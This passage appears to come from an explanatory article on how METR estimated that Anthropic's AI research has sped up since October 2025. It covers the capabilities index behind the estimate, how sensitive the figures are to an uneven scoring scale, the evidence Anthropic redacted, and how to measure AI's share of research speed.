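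The main public measure behind this estimate is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. METR found that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

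As with happiness surveys, we can calculate how uneven the scale would have to be to overturn the result. A speed-up of 1.9 would disappear if the points Anthropic has gained since October 2025 represented, on average, only 53% as much ability as the points it gained before. For a speed-up of 1.4, the figure is 71%, and for 1.1 it is 91%. The central estimate could therefore hold even if the scale were fairly uneven, but the lowest one could not. Nobody has measured how uneven the points are, and errors are most likely at the top of the scale. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

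METR also had evidence that doesn't come from the index, including data on training, computing power and staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check how far it supports the estimate independently of the index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anyone applying a threshold like that has to decide what counts as an equal amount of progress.

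METR tentatively estimates that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Measuring how much AI speeds up research doesn't require a scale of ability. Researchers could compare how long the same project takes with and without AI. If it took ten weeks without AI and five with it, AI would have doubled the project's speed, whatever scale was used to score the resulting models. Researchers would have to include the time people spend writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its work, and they would need enough different projects to represent what the company does.
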